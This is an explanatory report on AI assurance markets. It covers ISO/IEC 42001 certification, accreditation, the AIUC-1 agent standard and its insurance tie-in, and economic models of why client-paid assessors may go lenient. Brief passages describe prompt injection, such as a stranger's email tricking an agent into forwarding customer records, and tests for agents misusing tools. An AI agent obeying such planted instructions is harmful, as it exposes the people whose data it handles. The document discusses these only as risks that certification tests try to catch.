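# Open standards and paid verification in AI assurance

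## What does it mean to separate a standard from the checking of it?

AI assurance is the work of checking claims about AI systems and the companies that build them, and reporting the results to people who could not do the checks themselves. Much of this work now follows the same pattern as product safety, accounting and computer security. One body publishes a standard, which is a written set of requirements. These requirements are mainly controls, meaning safeguards such as rules, processes or technical barriers. Other organisations, mostly private firms, then charge companies a fee to check them against the standard.

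The pattern has reached frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the group by computing power, revenue or spending. Few outsiders can inspect these companies, so customers and regulators usually have to rely on an assessor to tell them whether the safeguards exist. How far they can trust the assessor depends on who wrote the requirements, who did the checking and who paid for it.

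### The roles

A standard setter writes the requirements. A scheme owner runs the certification programme built on them and decides who may assess against them. An assessor examines a company and gives a verdict. The assessed company supplies the evidence and, in most schemes, the fee. A relying party, such as a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public, acts on the verdict without having done the check. An accreditation body may also examine the assessor's competence and impartiality and formally approve it.

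One organisation can hold several of these roles. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, allows for a scheme owner that is itself an assessor, a government authority or a trade association. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization and IEC the International Electrotechnical Commission; the two publish many standards jointly.)

### One certificate, from the control to the customer

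In January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI. Schellman, an American assessment firm, issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body, accredits Schellman.

The route begins with a 51-page standard, which a joint committee of the two organisations drafted and ISO (2023) sells for 225 Swiss francs. It covers the "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation governs its AI. ISO states that the standard does not go into the details of specific AI applications.

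A company must, among other things, assess the effects that its AI systems could have on people and society. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025) gives a Schellman manager's view of the steps involved. The company first settles its role (producer, provider or user of AI) and the scope of its management system. It then carries out the impact assessment and a risk assessment, and uses the results to choose controls from the standard's annex. It must justify that choice in a document called a statement of applicability. The company also records its risks in a register, which it must be able to show to the auditor, according to *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026).

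The audit has two stages. In Stage 1, which takes one or two days, the auditors read the documents and check whether a method for impact assessment exists, who is responsible for it, and whether its design matches the requirement. They report "areas of concern", and the company typically has four to twelve weeks to deal with them. If more than six months pass, Stage 1 may have to start again. In Stage 2, which takes from three days to nine or more, the auditors interview the people who run each control and test whether the process works in practice as documented. They write up failures as nonconformities and recommend for or against certification, and a formal decision follows. NSAI, Ireland's national standards authority, sells the same certification and sets the audit time mainly by the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle.

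The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year that takes about a third as long as the original audit and often covers only a sample of the controls. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO/IEC, 2015), which sets the rules for certifiers of management systems, states that every audit works by sampling and so cannot guarantee full conformity. It also states that the certified company, not the certifier, is always responsible for meeting the standard.

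A few days on site should be enough to find out whether a company keeps a risk register and uses it, but that is far too little time to test a frontier model. Manimbo (2025) confirms in *ISO 42001* that the standard does not specifically mandate a penetration test or a red-team exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements of its certified framework. A reader can take this to mean that auditors found a process for testing, but cannot infer from it how the models performed.

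The customer is at the far end. Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials of its commercial products and gives out copies on request. The customer then needs to read the scope, because a certificate covers only the systems it names. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained in November 2024 covers Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, so someone who buys a different AI service from Amazon learns nothing about that service from it.

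The company buys the text of the standard from ISO and pays the assessor, which pays the accreditation body. The customer pays for the check only if the company passes on the cost in the price of the product. Manimbo puts Schellman's typical price between the $20,000s and the $40,000s for the first year, and at $13,000 to $20,000 or more for each of the next two. A full three-year cycle therefore costs roughly $46,000 to $90,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. The assessor receives about half of that only if the client stays after the first year.

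### Who checks the assessor

ISO does not certify anyone or let certified companies use its logo. It also does not decide who may certify. It recommends that certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, but each body chooses whether to seek accreditation. An unaccredited firm can therefore sell a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, and the buyer's customers have to notice that the firm is unaccredited.

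A certifier that wants accreditation applies to a national body such as ANAB, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) or the Dutch Raad voor Accreditatie. BSI (2026), a British certifier, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from all three. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the accreditation body judges a certifier by ISO/IEC 17021-1 and by a supplement on AI, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) published that supplement in July 2025, half a year after Anthropic announced its certificate, so certifiers issued the earliest AI certificates before any international rules specific to AI certifiers had been published.

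According to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures' page *Global ACI*, national accreditation bodies belong to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand that took over the work of two older federations on 1 January 2026. Under the society's recognition arrangement, a result from an assessor accredited in one country counts in others (Global ACI, 2026). Members qualify for the arrangement through peer assessment, in which accreditation bodies examine one another, and no higher body oversees them.

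It is still uncertain how much accreditation adds in AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways of raising the quality of assessors: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes assessors use, and accrediting firms. It put certifying professionals first and judged the market too young for accreditation to do much good, because there were few standards for accredited firms to work to. UKAS has since finished its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 and now takes regular applications.

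### Three meanings of "open"

People call a standard open when anyone can read it for free, when outsiders can help draft it, or when anyone can use it without a licence. A standard can be open in one of these ways and closed in another.

ISO/IEC 42001 is open mainly in its drafting. National standards bodies take part in the technical committees, as do governmental and non-governmental organisations in liaison with them. An outsider can, in principle, get a seat through a national body. Reading the finished standard costs money, and ISO and IEC forbid copying or posting their standards without written permission. According to the standards' forewords, some elements of a document may also be covered by patents. By contrast, anyone may download the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST and build on it for free. But Manimbo points out that it leads to no certificate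 with comparable international acceptance, and he thinks the formal certificate is part of what draws companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

The price of the text hardly matters to a company about to spend $30,000 on an audit, but it matters more to people who rely on the certificate. A journalist or a small customer who wants to know what Anthropic's certificate refers to must pay 225 francs for the requirements and another 159 for the AI rules that bind the auditors.

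### Certification, attestation, evaluation, declaration

People in AI policy often mix up "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance", though the words name different products. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) finds that writers use them interchangeably in some places and distinctly in others, and blames this inconsistency for mismatched expectations.

Certification is a statement by an independent body that a company or product meets a standard. In a self-declaration, the company makes that statement itself. ISO/IEC call both "attestation", their general word for any statement of conformity. Accountants use the word more narrowly, as this section does, for a professional opinion on a company's own description of its controls. One example is the SOC 2 report, which many software firms show to business customers. The company describes its controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on the description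 and, in the fuller version, on whether tests showed that the controls worked over a period. Strictly speaking, nobody "passes" SOC 2, because the result is a report, including any exceptions, that the reader has to judge.

Evaluation means measuring what a system does. An evaluator might test how much a model can help a novice break into a network and publish the score without ruling on whether the model meets any standard. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, blurs this distinction by combining governance requirements with technical tests. Still, a management system certificate and a model evaluation cover different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

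Independence comes in degrees. Bogen places a company's assessment of itself at the low end, a check by a credible and reasonably disinterested outsider in the middle, and at the high end a check by an outsider who faces no limits on what to examine or how to describe the findings. Paid certification belongs in the middle at best, because the client proposes the scope. ISO/IEC treat a check by a consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control as the company checking itself. By that definition, a paid assessor can still be independent, but not if the client controls it. It is hard to say whether a client who can choose, pay and replace its assessor controls it in practice.

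### Other ways to organise the work

A single body can write the standard, test against it and certify, as Underwriters Laboratories did in American electrical safety for most of the twentieth century. The advantages are that the people who wrote a requirement know what they meant by it, and a company cannot seek a more lenient reading from a rival certifier. The drawbacks are that nobody outside the body is in a position to notice when its tests are poor, and that it has a reason to write requirements its own laboratories can sell tests for. These roles also overlap in the ISO system. BSI and NSAI, the national standards bodies of Britain and Ireland, help draft international standards and also sell certification.

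A state can send its own inspectors, as nuclear regulators do. An inspector with legal powers can demand documents that a company would rather keep private, and does not lose a client by failing the company. ISO/IEC expressly allow certifiers to be government bodies, with or without regulatory authority. The main thing governments lack is enough people who understand frontier models.

Self-declaration is the cheapest option. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since companies may judge themselves more forgivingly than an outsider would. The agency acknowledged that developers have the best access to their own systems and that their internal evaluations were, at the time, more mature than outside ones. It also noted that forcing companies to publish these evaluations could make them less frank.

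### The case for the split, and the worry about it

Separating a standard from the checking of it lets twenty assessors work from one text, so a customer can compare their verdicts. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA expects audits to weigh many factors, and outsiders can follow that weighing only if the auditor discloses scope and method. Separation also lets assessors compete on price and skill, and a firm that works in several schemes can cover them in one visit. This competition is useful only if customers can tell a careful assessor from a careless one, and the UK government's roadmap describes the quality of the services on sale as unclear.

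Capacity is probably the strongest argument for leaving the checking to private firms. The UK roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and about 12,500 people working in it, far more than a new inspectorate could hire quickly. These figures somewhat overstate the available capacity, because independent assessors make up a relatively small part of that market. The firms also report trouble finding staff with the right skills and getting clients to share information about their systems. A private market can recruit faster than a ministry, but it does not by itself solve either problem.

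However, under the client-pays model, the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. The certification industry's own rulebook, from ISO/IEC, classes a certifier's income from its clients as a potential threat to impartiality. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), a summary by an American accreditation body, omits the word "potential". Other threats in the rulebook include reviewing one's own work, becoming too familiar with the people being audited, and intimidation, for which ISO/IEC's example is the fear of being replaced.

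Accreditation bodies address only peripheral parts of the problem. Italy's ACCREDIA (2020) bars certifiers from selling management-system consultancy, and a certifier that has run a company's internal audits must wait two years before certifying it. When a certifier depends on one large client, ACCREDIA inspects it more often and studies its balance sheet, but allows the dependence if the certifier addresses it in its own risk analysis. For some of the side services certifiers sell, ACCREDIA admits that the accounts almost never contain the figures its inspectors would need. None of these rules addresses the fee itself. Dependence on one client is also more likely in frontier AI than in most industries, because a certifier that specialised in frontier developers would have only a handful of possible clients.

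Schellman is a licensed accounting firm, a payment card assessor and an ISO certifier, so it can act as the assessor in each of the schemes below. PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards.

| Role | PCI DSS | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard setter | PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the card brands | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | Joint committee of ISO and IEC |
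| Scheme owner | The same council; the card brands enforce compliance | AICPA | No single owner |
| Assessor | Qualified Security Assessor; many smaller merchants assess themselves | Accounting firm | Certification body |
| Who approves the assessor | The council | State accountancy boards, with peer review by other firms | National accreditation body, if the assessor seeks approval |
| Assessed company | Merchants and firms that process card data | Software and other service firms | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
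| Main relying parties | Card brands and banks | Business customers | Customers, regulators, the public |
| Result | Report on compliance | Opinion in a report | Three-year certificate |

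## Who writes AI standards today, and who sells the checking?

By late 2026 a company could buy several kinds of outside assessment of its AI. ISO and IEC, the US agency NIST, a cloud security association and a San Francisco start-up have all published requirements or guidance on AI, and accountants have extended their older reports to cover it. Many accounting firms and certifiers sell checks against more than one of these texts. Most of the checks concern how a company manages its AI. Checks against the start-up's standard, AIUC-1, also involve attacking the product to see how it behaves. The start-up writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests and sells insurance to companies that pass.

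### Standards with and without a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 has the most developed system for overseeing certifiers. Its companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, covers impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing, as well as what auditors and technical experts must know about AI. Accreditation bodies have begun to use it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form to which India's accreditation board has added the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006. The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column, and the board's assessors complete the rest. A review like this can establish that a certifier has a procedure for choosing competent auditors, but it is harder to tell from the documents whether the auditor sent to an AI company understands its models.

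The first certifiers were in business before these rules existed. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an American accounting firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is guidance with no direct route to certification. The same is true of NIST's 2025 draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. A company can announce that it follows the framework, and there is no scheme owner to dispute the claim. Assessors still earn money from the framework indirectly, because paid schemes borrow its contents. Schellman (2026) lists the framework among the sources that AIUC-1 puts into practice.

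The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit association, keeps a public register called STAR, where providers of cloud and AI services publish their security and privacy controls. Its AI requirements are in the AI Controls Matrix. The register already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that listed companies could also display a "trustmark" for AIUC-1. Customers benefit because they can look up a provider without going through its sales department. But the announcement doesn't mention any new check before a company displays the mark. The Alliance is also a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its register displays certification for a standard it helped write.

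SOC 2 reports cover a software firm's general controls, but Zeltser points out that they don't cover the risks specific to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves using other software. A SOC 2 report on a customer-service agent might describe in detail who can log in to the servers, but not whether a stranger's email could trick the agent into forwarding customer records. In its guidelines for auditing AI applications, the Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors who receive a SOC 2 report to check whether its scope included AI risks.

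Accountants want to do more of this work. In July 2025 the American and Canadian accounting institutes published a joint paper on their members' role in AI assurance. CPA Canada's press release, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), describes accountants as "uniquely positioned" for this role and names PwC as a firm that already offers such services.

Many of the sellers are much smaller than PwC. The companies that the UK government counted in the British market have an average of about 24 people doing this work, and one frontier developer would be a very large client for a team of that size.

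### What frontier developers hold

Anthropic and Amazon, which both train general-purpose models, hold the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates described earlier. The certificates cover how each company manages its AI and do not measure what its models can do.

AIUC-1 has so far attracted mainly companies that sell applications. LRQA, a certification body that works with the scheme, names UiPath (office automation), Intercom (customer service) and ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) as early adopters. KPMG's American firm has had one of its AI tools certified. None of these is a frontier developer. If a frontier developer obtained a certificate, it would cover a particular agent, not how the company trains its models, guards them against theft or uses unreleased ones internally.

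### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025. Its standard has more than 50 controls in six domains, which Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes from the point of view of a manager at Schellman:

- **Data and privacy:** policies on customer data, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training.
- **Security:** defences against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read.
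- **Safety:** testing for harmful outputs, and human review of the outputs that a filter flags.
- **Reliability:** tests for hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact) and for use of tools without permission.
- **Accountability:** named owners, approval processes and plans for failures.
- **Society:** guardrails against misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or in ways that threaten national security.

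Anyone can read the full text of AIUC-1 on its website, which makes it easier to access than ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also lets selected outsiders contribute to drafting. It takes advice from a consortium of corporate security chiefs, which had more than 60 members in February 2026 and later passed 250, and from technical contributors that include Stanford, MIT, MITRE, Google Cloud and Cisco. Some contributors are also customers. UiPath, a founding technical contributor, planned its own AIUC-1 audit, according to TechIntelPro. AIUC publishes the standard and employs its lead. In Zeltser's view, AIUC calls the framework a "standard" on its own authority.

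AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large group of controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. Agents change fast enough for frequent revisions to matter, and ISO could not revise a standard that quickly. But two certificates issued six months apart may refer to different requirements, so a customer comparing them has to check which version each company met.

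#### From first visit to certificate

Sigman says the whole process takes about four to eight weeks for most organisations. The client first chooses which of its agents to submit. AIUC's staff collect policies, technical documents and test procedures, and compare them with the standard. They work with the client to close the gaps, which can mean rewriting policies or changing the technical set-up. AIUC then attacks the agent with scenarios based on real incidents and records how often it hallucinates, leaks data, misuses tools or produces harmful output. Finally, an outside auditor examines the evidence.

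The auditor and AIUC divide the work. According to Schellman's announcement of its appointment, AIUC does the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and handles the reporting. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as the "Operational Controls Audit", a check of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The auditor's work can still be technical, since Sensiba says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, which is more than a management-system audit normally requires.

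The tests go well beyond anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but their scale is easy to misread. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Mindgard explains that this figure counts variations within categories. The same prompt injection might come directly from a user, be hidden in a web page or be written in another language, and each version adds to the total. The number of attacks matters less than whether the scenarios suit the agent. An agent that writes and runs code can fail in ways that a telephone agent cannot, and a library built mostly from one kind of agent's failures would make the other look safer than it is.

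Tests also matter less in some domains than in others. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements on matters of judgement. Mindgard disagrees about safety, which it lists with security and reliability as a domain that requires adversarial testing, but it does not list society. So a company may be able to pass the society domain, the one closest to the large-scale harms people fear from frontier models, largely with documents.

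#### Scope and retests

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the client decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A firm with five agents could submit the most cautious one. Zeltser recommends that customers find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, since a certificate for "the agent" usually leaves out something the customer uses.

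The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. The retests improve on the older schemes, because annual audits alone would be of little use for a product whose underlying model may be replaced several times a year. Their weak point is the handling of failures, since Mindgard finds no public rule on how long a company has to fix one or what happens to its certificate in the meantime. Zeltser tells customers to ask for evidence from the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

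#### Who approves the auditors

AIUC authorises the firms that audit against AIUC-1. Schellman became the first in February 2026. According to Sensiba's announcement, later auditors receive provisional accreditation during a witness audit, in which AIUC watches the firm at work on a real client. They receive full accreditation once they have completed that audit to AIUC-1's standards. Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other firms in the scheme, and BSI has also joined.

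Watching a real audit tests a certifier's competence better than reading its documents does. But no outside body approves AIUC, whereas a certifier in the ISO system can seek approval from a national accreditation body.

| Task | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirements | Joint committee of ISO and IEC | AIUC, with its consortium |
| Approving assessors | National accreditation body, if the assessor seeks approval | AIUC |
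| Helping the client close gaps | The client itself or a separate consultant | AIUC |
| Attacking the product | Not required | AIUC |
| Auditing controls | Certification body | Approved auditor |
| Issuing the certificate | Certification body | AIUC |
| Selling insurance to certified companies | Not part of the scheme | AIUC, on behalf of an insurer |

### From a certificate to an insurance policy

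A certified company can then choose to buy insurance for its agent. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC ties the price and availability of cover to audit results, so safer systems get better terms. In Fortune (2025), Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compared this to the discount drivers get for airbags and anti-lock brakes. He regards insurance as a third way between regulation, which is hard to get right, and voluntary promises, which companies were already retreating from.

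ElevenLabs bought the first policy in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that it covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks. ElevenLabs announced that its customers could insure voice agents "just like any other employee". AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

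The airbag comparison depends on knowing how much a safeguard reduces losses. Car insurers can estimate this from decades of claims, but there are few AI claims so far. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that nobody has publicly shown how a test score translates into the frequency and size of losses. Proeve adds that an agent's hallucination score depends on who tests it and with what questions, and can change when the developer updates the model or the agent moves to another kind of business. Proeve also cites a June 2026 report in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re judged current evaluation methods unfit for underwriting. Discounts for good results may still push companies to fix obvious faults, but for now insurers can only make an informed guess at how large the discounts should be.

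### The objection to one company in so many roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the most consequential question about the framework. Zeltser also reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

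AIUC has a reason to want its clients to pass, because a company that fails brings in no certificate renewals or insurance commission. An auditor who regularly found faults that AIUC had overlooked would embarrass the body that approves it. An organization that writes a standard and has its own test library has little reason to add requirements that the library cannot test. These conflicts do not mean that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed, but Zeltser and Korman argue that an outsider would find it hard to tell if it had.

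In AIUC-1, AIUC helps clients rewrite their policies and repair their safeguards, then tests those safeguards and issues the certificate. The ISO rules treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to impartiality. Schellman, which audits the controls, advertises that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but its independence applies only to that audit and not to AIUC's tests.

AIUC also has personal ties to the frontier developers. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's first funding round of $15 million. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote an AIUC report on insurance. These ties matter little while AIUC certifies voice agents and office software, but they would matter a great deal if it certified an Anthropic agent, because it would be judging a company that one of its investors co-founded.

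One argument for the arrangement is that it limits assessor shopping. Clients can choose their auditor, and Zeltser warns that competition for repeat business may make auditors less thorough, as promises of "fast and easy" reports have done in SOC 2. But clients cannot choose a more lenient testing firm, because AIUC runs all the tests. According to the programme notes for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and Schellman's Danny Manimbo, an agent either passes thousands of simulated attacks or does not. This is a fair reply to worries about the auditors, but it does not address the problem of a tester setting its own pass mark.

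### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Zeltser compares the scheme to credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. AIUC's main reply is that insurance gives it a reason to be strict, since its founders say that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The programme notes for Dattani's interview use the phrase "skin in the game". This would be a strong answer if AIUC paid the claims itself, because one large claim could wipe out the profit from many certificates.

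But an outside insurer pays the claims. AIUC is a coverholder at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which means an insurer there has authorised it to sell policies and agree terms within set limits. Insurance Thought Leadership identifies the insurer as Beazley. AgentInsured explains that under such a contract, the insurer's syndicate bears the risk, and customers are covered even if the coverholder goes out of business before they claim.

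AIUC earns a commission on the premiums. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says part of the commission may depend on how few claims come in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company pays a premium of $200,000. AIUC keeps $40,000 and will earn another $20,000 if claims stay low. If the agent then causes an insured loss of $5 million, the syndicate pays the $5 million. AIUC keeps its $40,000 but forgoes the $20,000, which is 0.4% of the insured loss.

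AIUC could lose more than its bonus. A run of bad claims could lead Beazley, the insurer, to withdraw AIUC's authority, leaving it with no policies to sell. Beazley also has its own money at risk and can audit AIUC's decisions against the criteria in their contract. Beazley's exposure is probably the best safeguard in the arrangement, but how much it helps depends on whether Beazley examines the test results themselves or only checks that AIUC followed the agreed criteria.

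Even this discipline reaches only part of the scheme. If a company gets certified but buys no policy, it pays AIUC for the certificate, and neither AIUC nor Beazley is exposed to any claim. The ElevenLabs policy covers hallucinations and data leaks, so the insurer might pay nothing for the kinds of harm the society domain addresses. When a certified agent fails, a general liability insurer that has never dealt with AIUC may have to pay instead. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that AIUC's own study found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies that were not designed for them.

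Insurers can also take years to discover that customers lack the safeguards they claim to have. Proeve recalls that applicants for cyber insurance used to tick "yes" when asked about multi-factor authentication, but half the time had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check for themselves only after the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021. AIUC's tests are much better than a ticked box. But the market for dedicated AI liability cover is still so small that Proeve calls its premiums "immaterial", and with so few policies, a few years with few claims would reveal little about whether the tests were strict.

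Proeve concludes that the evaluator and the insurer should be separate, because data from an evaluator that also insures is no longer independent. AIUC and Armilla, both Lloyd's coverholders, each test AI systems and sell insurance for them. If the roles were separated, the evaluator would lose even the weak incentive that a commission provides, and would again depend on fees from the companies it tests unless insurers or customers paid it instead.

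### The accountants' joint offering

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which owns SOC 2, joined with AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk these systems pose. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of two existing products, a SOC 2 report and AIUC-1.

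The combination makes sense for customers because a SOC 2 report covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent. It also suits both sellers, since accounting firms get a technical product they would have struggled to build alone, and AIUC gets access to a profession whose reports business customers already ask for. The compliance software trade has moved in the same direction. Drata, which sells audit preparation tools, added AIUC-1 to its product in July, according to its *New Framework Support* (2026). As more firms earn money from a standard, customers are more likely to ask for it, whether or not anyone has shown that certified agents fail less often.

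The accountants bring some outside supervision, since state boards license them and other firms review their work. But AIUC's approved auditors already included accounting firms, and that supervision never covered AIUC's tests. If AIUC still writes the requirements, runs the tests and sets the pass mark in the joint offering, Zeltser's and Korman's objection applies there too.

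## Why might an assessor paid by its client go easy?

An assessor that fails a paying client may lose that client. It can keep the fee by passing a client that should have failed, but it then risks its reputation if the truth comes out. Economists have modelled this choice for credit rating, auditing and product certification, and have identified when the risk to reputation is large enough to keep an assessor strict.

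### The honesty condition

Let g be the assessor's gain from pleasing the client, usually the profit on fees it would otherwise lose. Let p be the chance that a false pass comes to light, and V the future profit the assessor would then lose. Staying strict pays if

pV ≥ g

Suppose an assessor gains $200,000 by keeping a client happy and would lose $10 million if outsiders caught it giving a false pass (both figures are invented). It has a financial reason to stay strict only if the chance of exposure is at least 2%. For a laboratory that tests kettles, the chance is probably well above that, since thousands of households use each model every day.

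The chance is lower when failures are rare or hidden. A false pass is usually discovered only if something goes wrong and somebody traces the failure to a fault the assessor should have reported. If 5% of false passes end in a serious failure and investigators trace half of those to the assessor, p is 2.5% and the condition just holds. If only 1% end in a serious failure, p falls to 0.5%, and the assessor would need $40 million at stake. The harms people fear most from frontier AI, such as the theft of a model or its use in a large attack, are rare, so an assessor could go easy for years before a failure exposed it. A developer may also keep quiet about a break-in.

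Even after a public failure, it can be hard to show that the assessor was to blame. Audits work by sampling, so an assessor can reply that the fault lay outside its sample. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) derives a version of the honesty condition for credit rating agencies. It assumes that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption it describes as "somewhat extreme". Delay also weakens the threat. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of $10 million ten years from now is worth about $3.9 million today, and p would have to be above 5%.

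The number of clients also matters. If each client is worth $200,000 in profit, a V of $10 million means fifty clients. An assessor with five such clients has only $1 million to lose, so p must be at least 20%. A firm that specialised in frontier developers would be in roughly this position.

The condition assumes the assessor cares only about money. Many auditors would refuse to sign a false report at any price, and others who would never take a bribe may still give a familiar client the benefit of the doubt.

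### Why honest certification tends towards monopoly

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, studies the same choice in a market that repeats forever. In each period a new producer arrives with one product, whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Consumers would pay a price equal to the quality if they could see it, but they discover it only after use. Without a certifier, every product sells for the average quality, 1/2.

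In Strausz's model, a certifier can inspect the product at a cost c and announce its quality for a fee f. At a fee of 1/4, the better half of producers buy. The certifier can also skip the inspection and announce top quality in return for a bribe b, which is worth λb to the certifier. λ is at most 1 because favours are often less convenient than cash. Strausz's example is Andersen, Enron's auditor, which allegedly got lucrative side deals. If consumers catch a single false announcement, they never trust that certifier again.

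Rearranged slightly, Strausz's condition for honesty is

[δ/(1−δ)] × (1−2f)(f−c) ≥ λ(1−f)

Here δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The left side is V, the profit from all future honest work, and the right side is g, the value of the most dangerous bribe. The term p does not appear because consumers detect every false announcement.

In the simplest case, inspection is free and λ is 1. At a fee of 1/4, the certifier earns an average of 1/8 per period and could take a bribe of 3/4. It stays honest if δ is at least 0.86. If two certifiers split the market at the same fee, each earns only 1/16 per period but could still take the full bribe, so each stays honest only if δ is at least 0.92. Strausz therefore concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly. Price competition pushes the fee down to the lowest level at which any certifier would stay honest, and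 at that fee only a certifier with the whole market would.

The same reasoning explains why producers use an outside certifier. If ten producers took turns selling and each vouched for its own goods, each would risk its reputation only every tenth period, and δ would have to be at least 0.96. A single certifier working for all ten risks its future fees from the whole market with each verdict.

Strausz concludes that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 could make capture more likely. The American law separated auditing from consulting after Enron, which removed future income that an auditor stood to lose by cheating. By that logic, AIUC's many roles in AIUC-1 give it more to lose as well as more reasons to be lenient.

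This argument depends heavily on consumers detecting false announcements. If they caught only one in fifty, the monopolist in the example would need a δ of about 0.997, meaning it would have to care almost as much about the distant future as about today. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection calls for a more complicated theory.

### Shopping among honest assessors

Assessor shopping can make certificates less reliable even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that 70 of 100 firms are careful and 30 are careless. An assessor passes a careful firm 95% of the time and mistakenly passes a careless one 10% of the time. If each firm tries once, 66.5 careful firms and 3 careless ones get a certificate on average, so 4.3% of certified firms are careless.

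If each firm can try up to three assessors without disclosing failures, the chance that a careless firm fails all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so 27.1% of careless firms are certified. Their share of certified firms rises to 10.4%, even though each assessor is as accurate as before.

This calculation assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent, meaning that a careless firm's chance of fooling the second assessor is the same whether or not it fooled the first. If all three use the same tests and overlook the same faults, further tries gain the firm nothing. But a firm may learn from each rejection how to present its evidence, which would improve its chances.

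| Tries allowed | Careful firms certified, of 70 | Careless firms certified, of 30 | Careless share of certified firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66.5 | 3.0 | 4.3% |
| Three, with identical mistakes | 66.5 | 3.0 | 4.3% |
| Three, with independent mistakes | 70.0 | 8.1 | 10.4% |
| Three, with a careless firm's chances rising from 10% to 20% to 30% | 70.0 | 14.9 | 17.5% |

A firm that fixes its faults between attempts is no longer careless and deserves its certificate. But a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether the firm fixed its faults or just kept trying until it passed. At current prices for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a frontier developer could easily afford three attempts.

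Sellers may also start with the strictest assessor. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) find conditions under which a seller first applies to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret, then tries a less demanding one if rejected.

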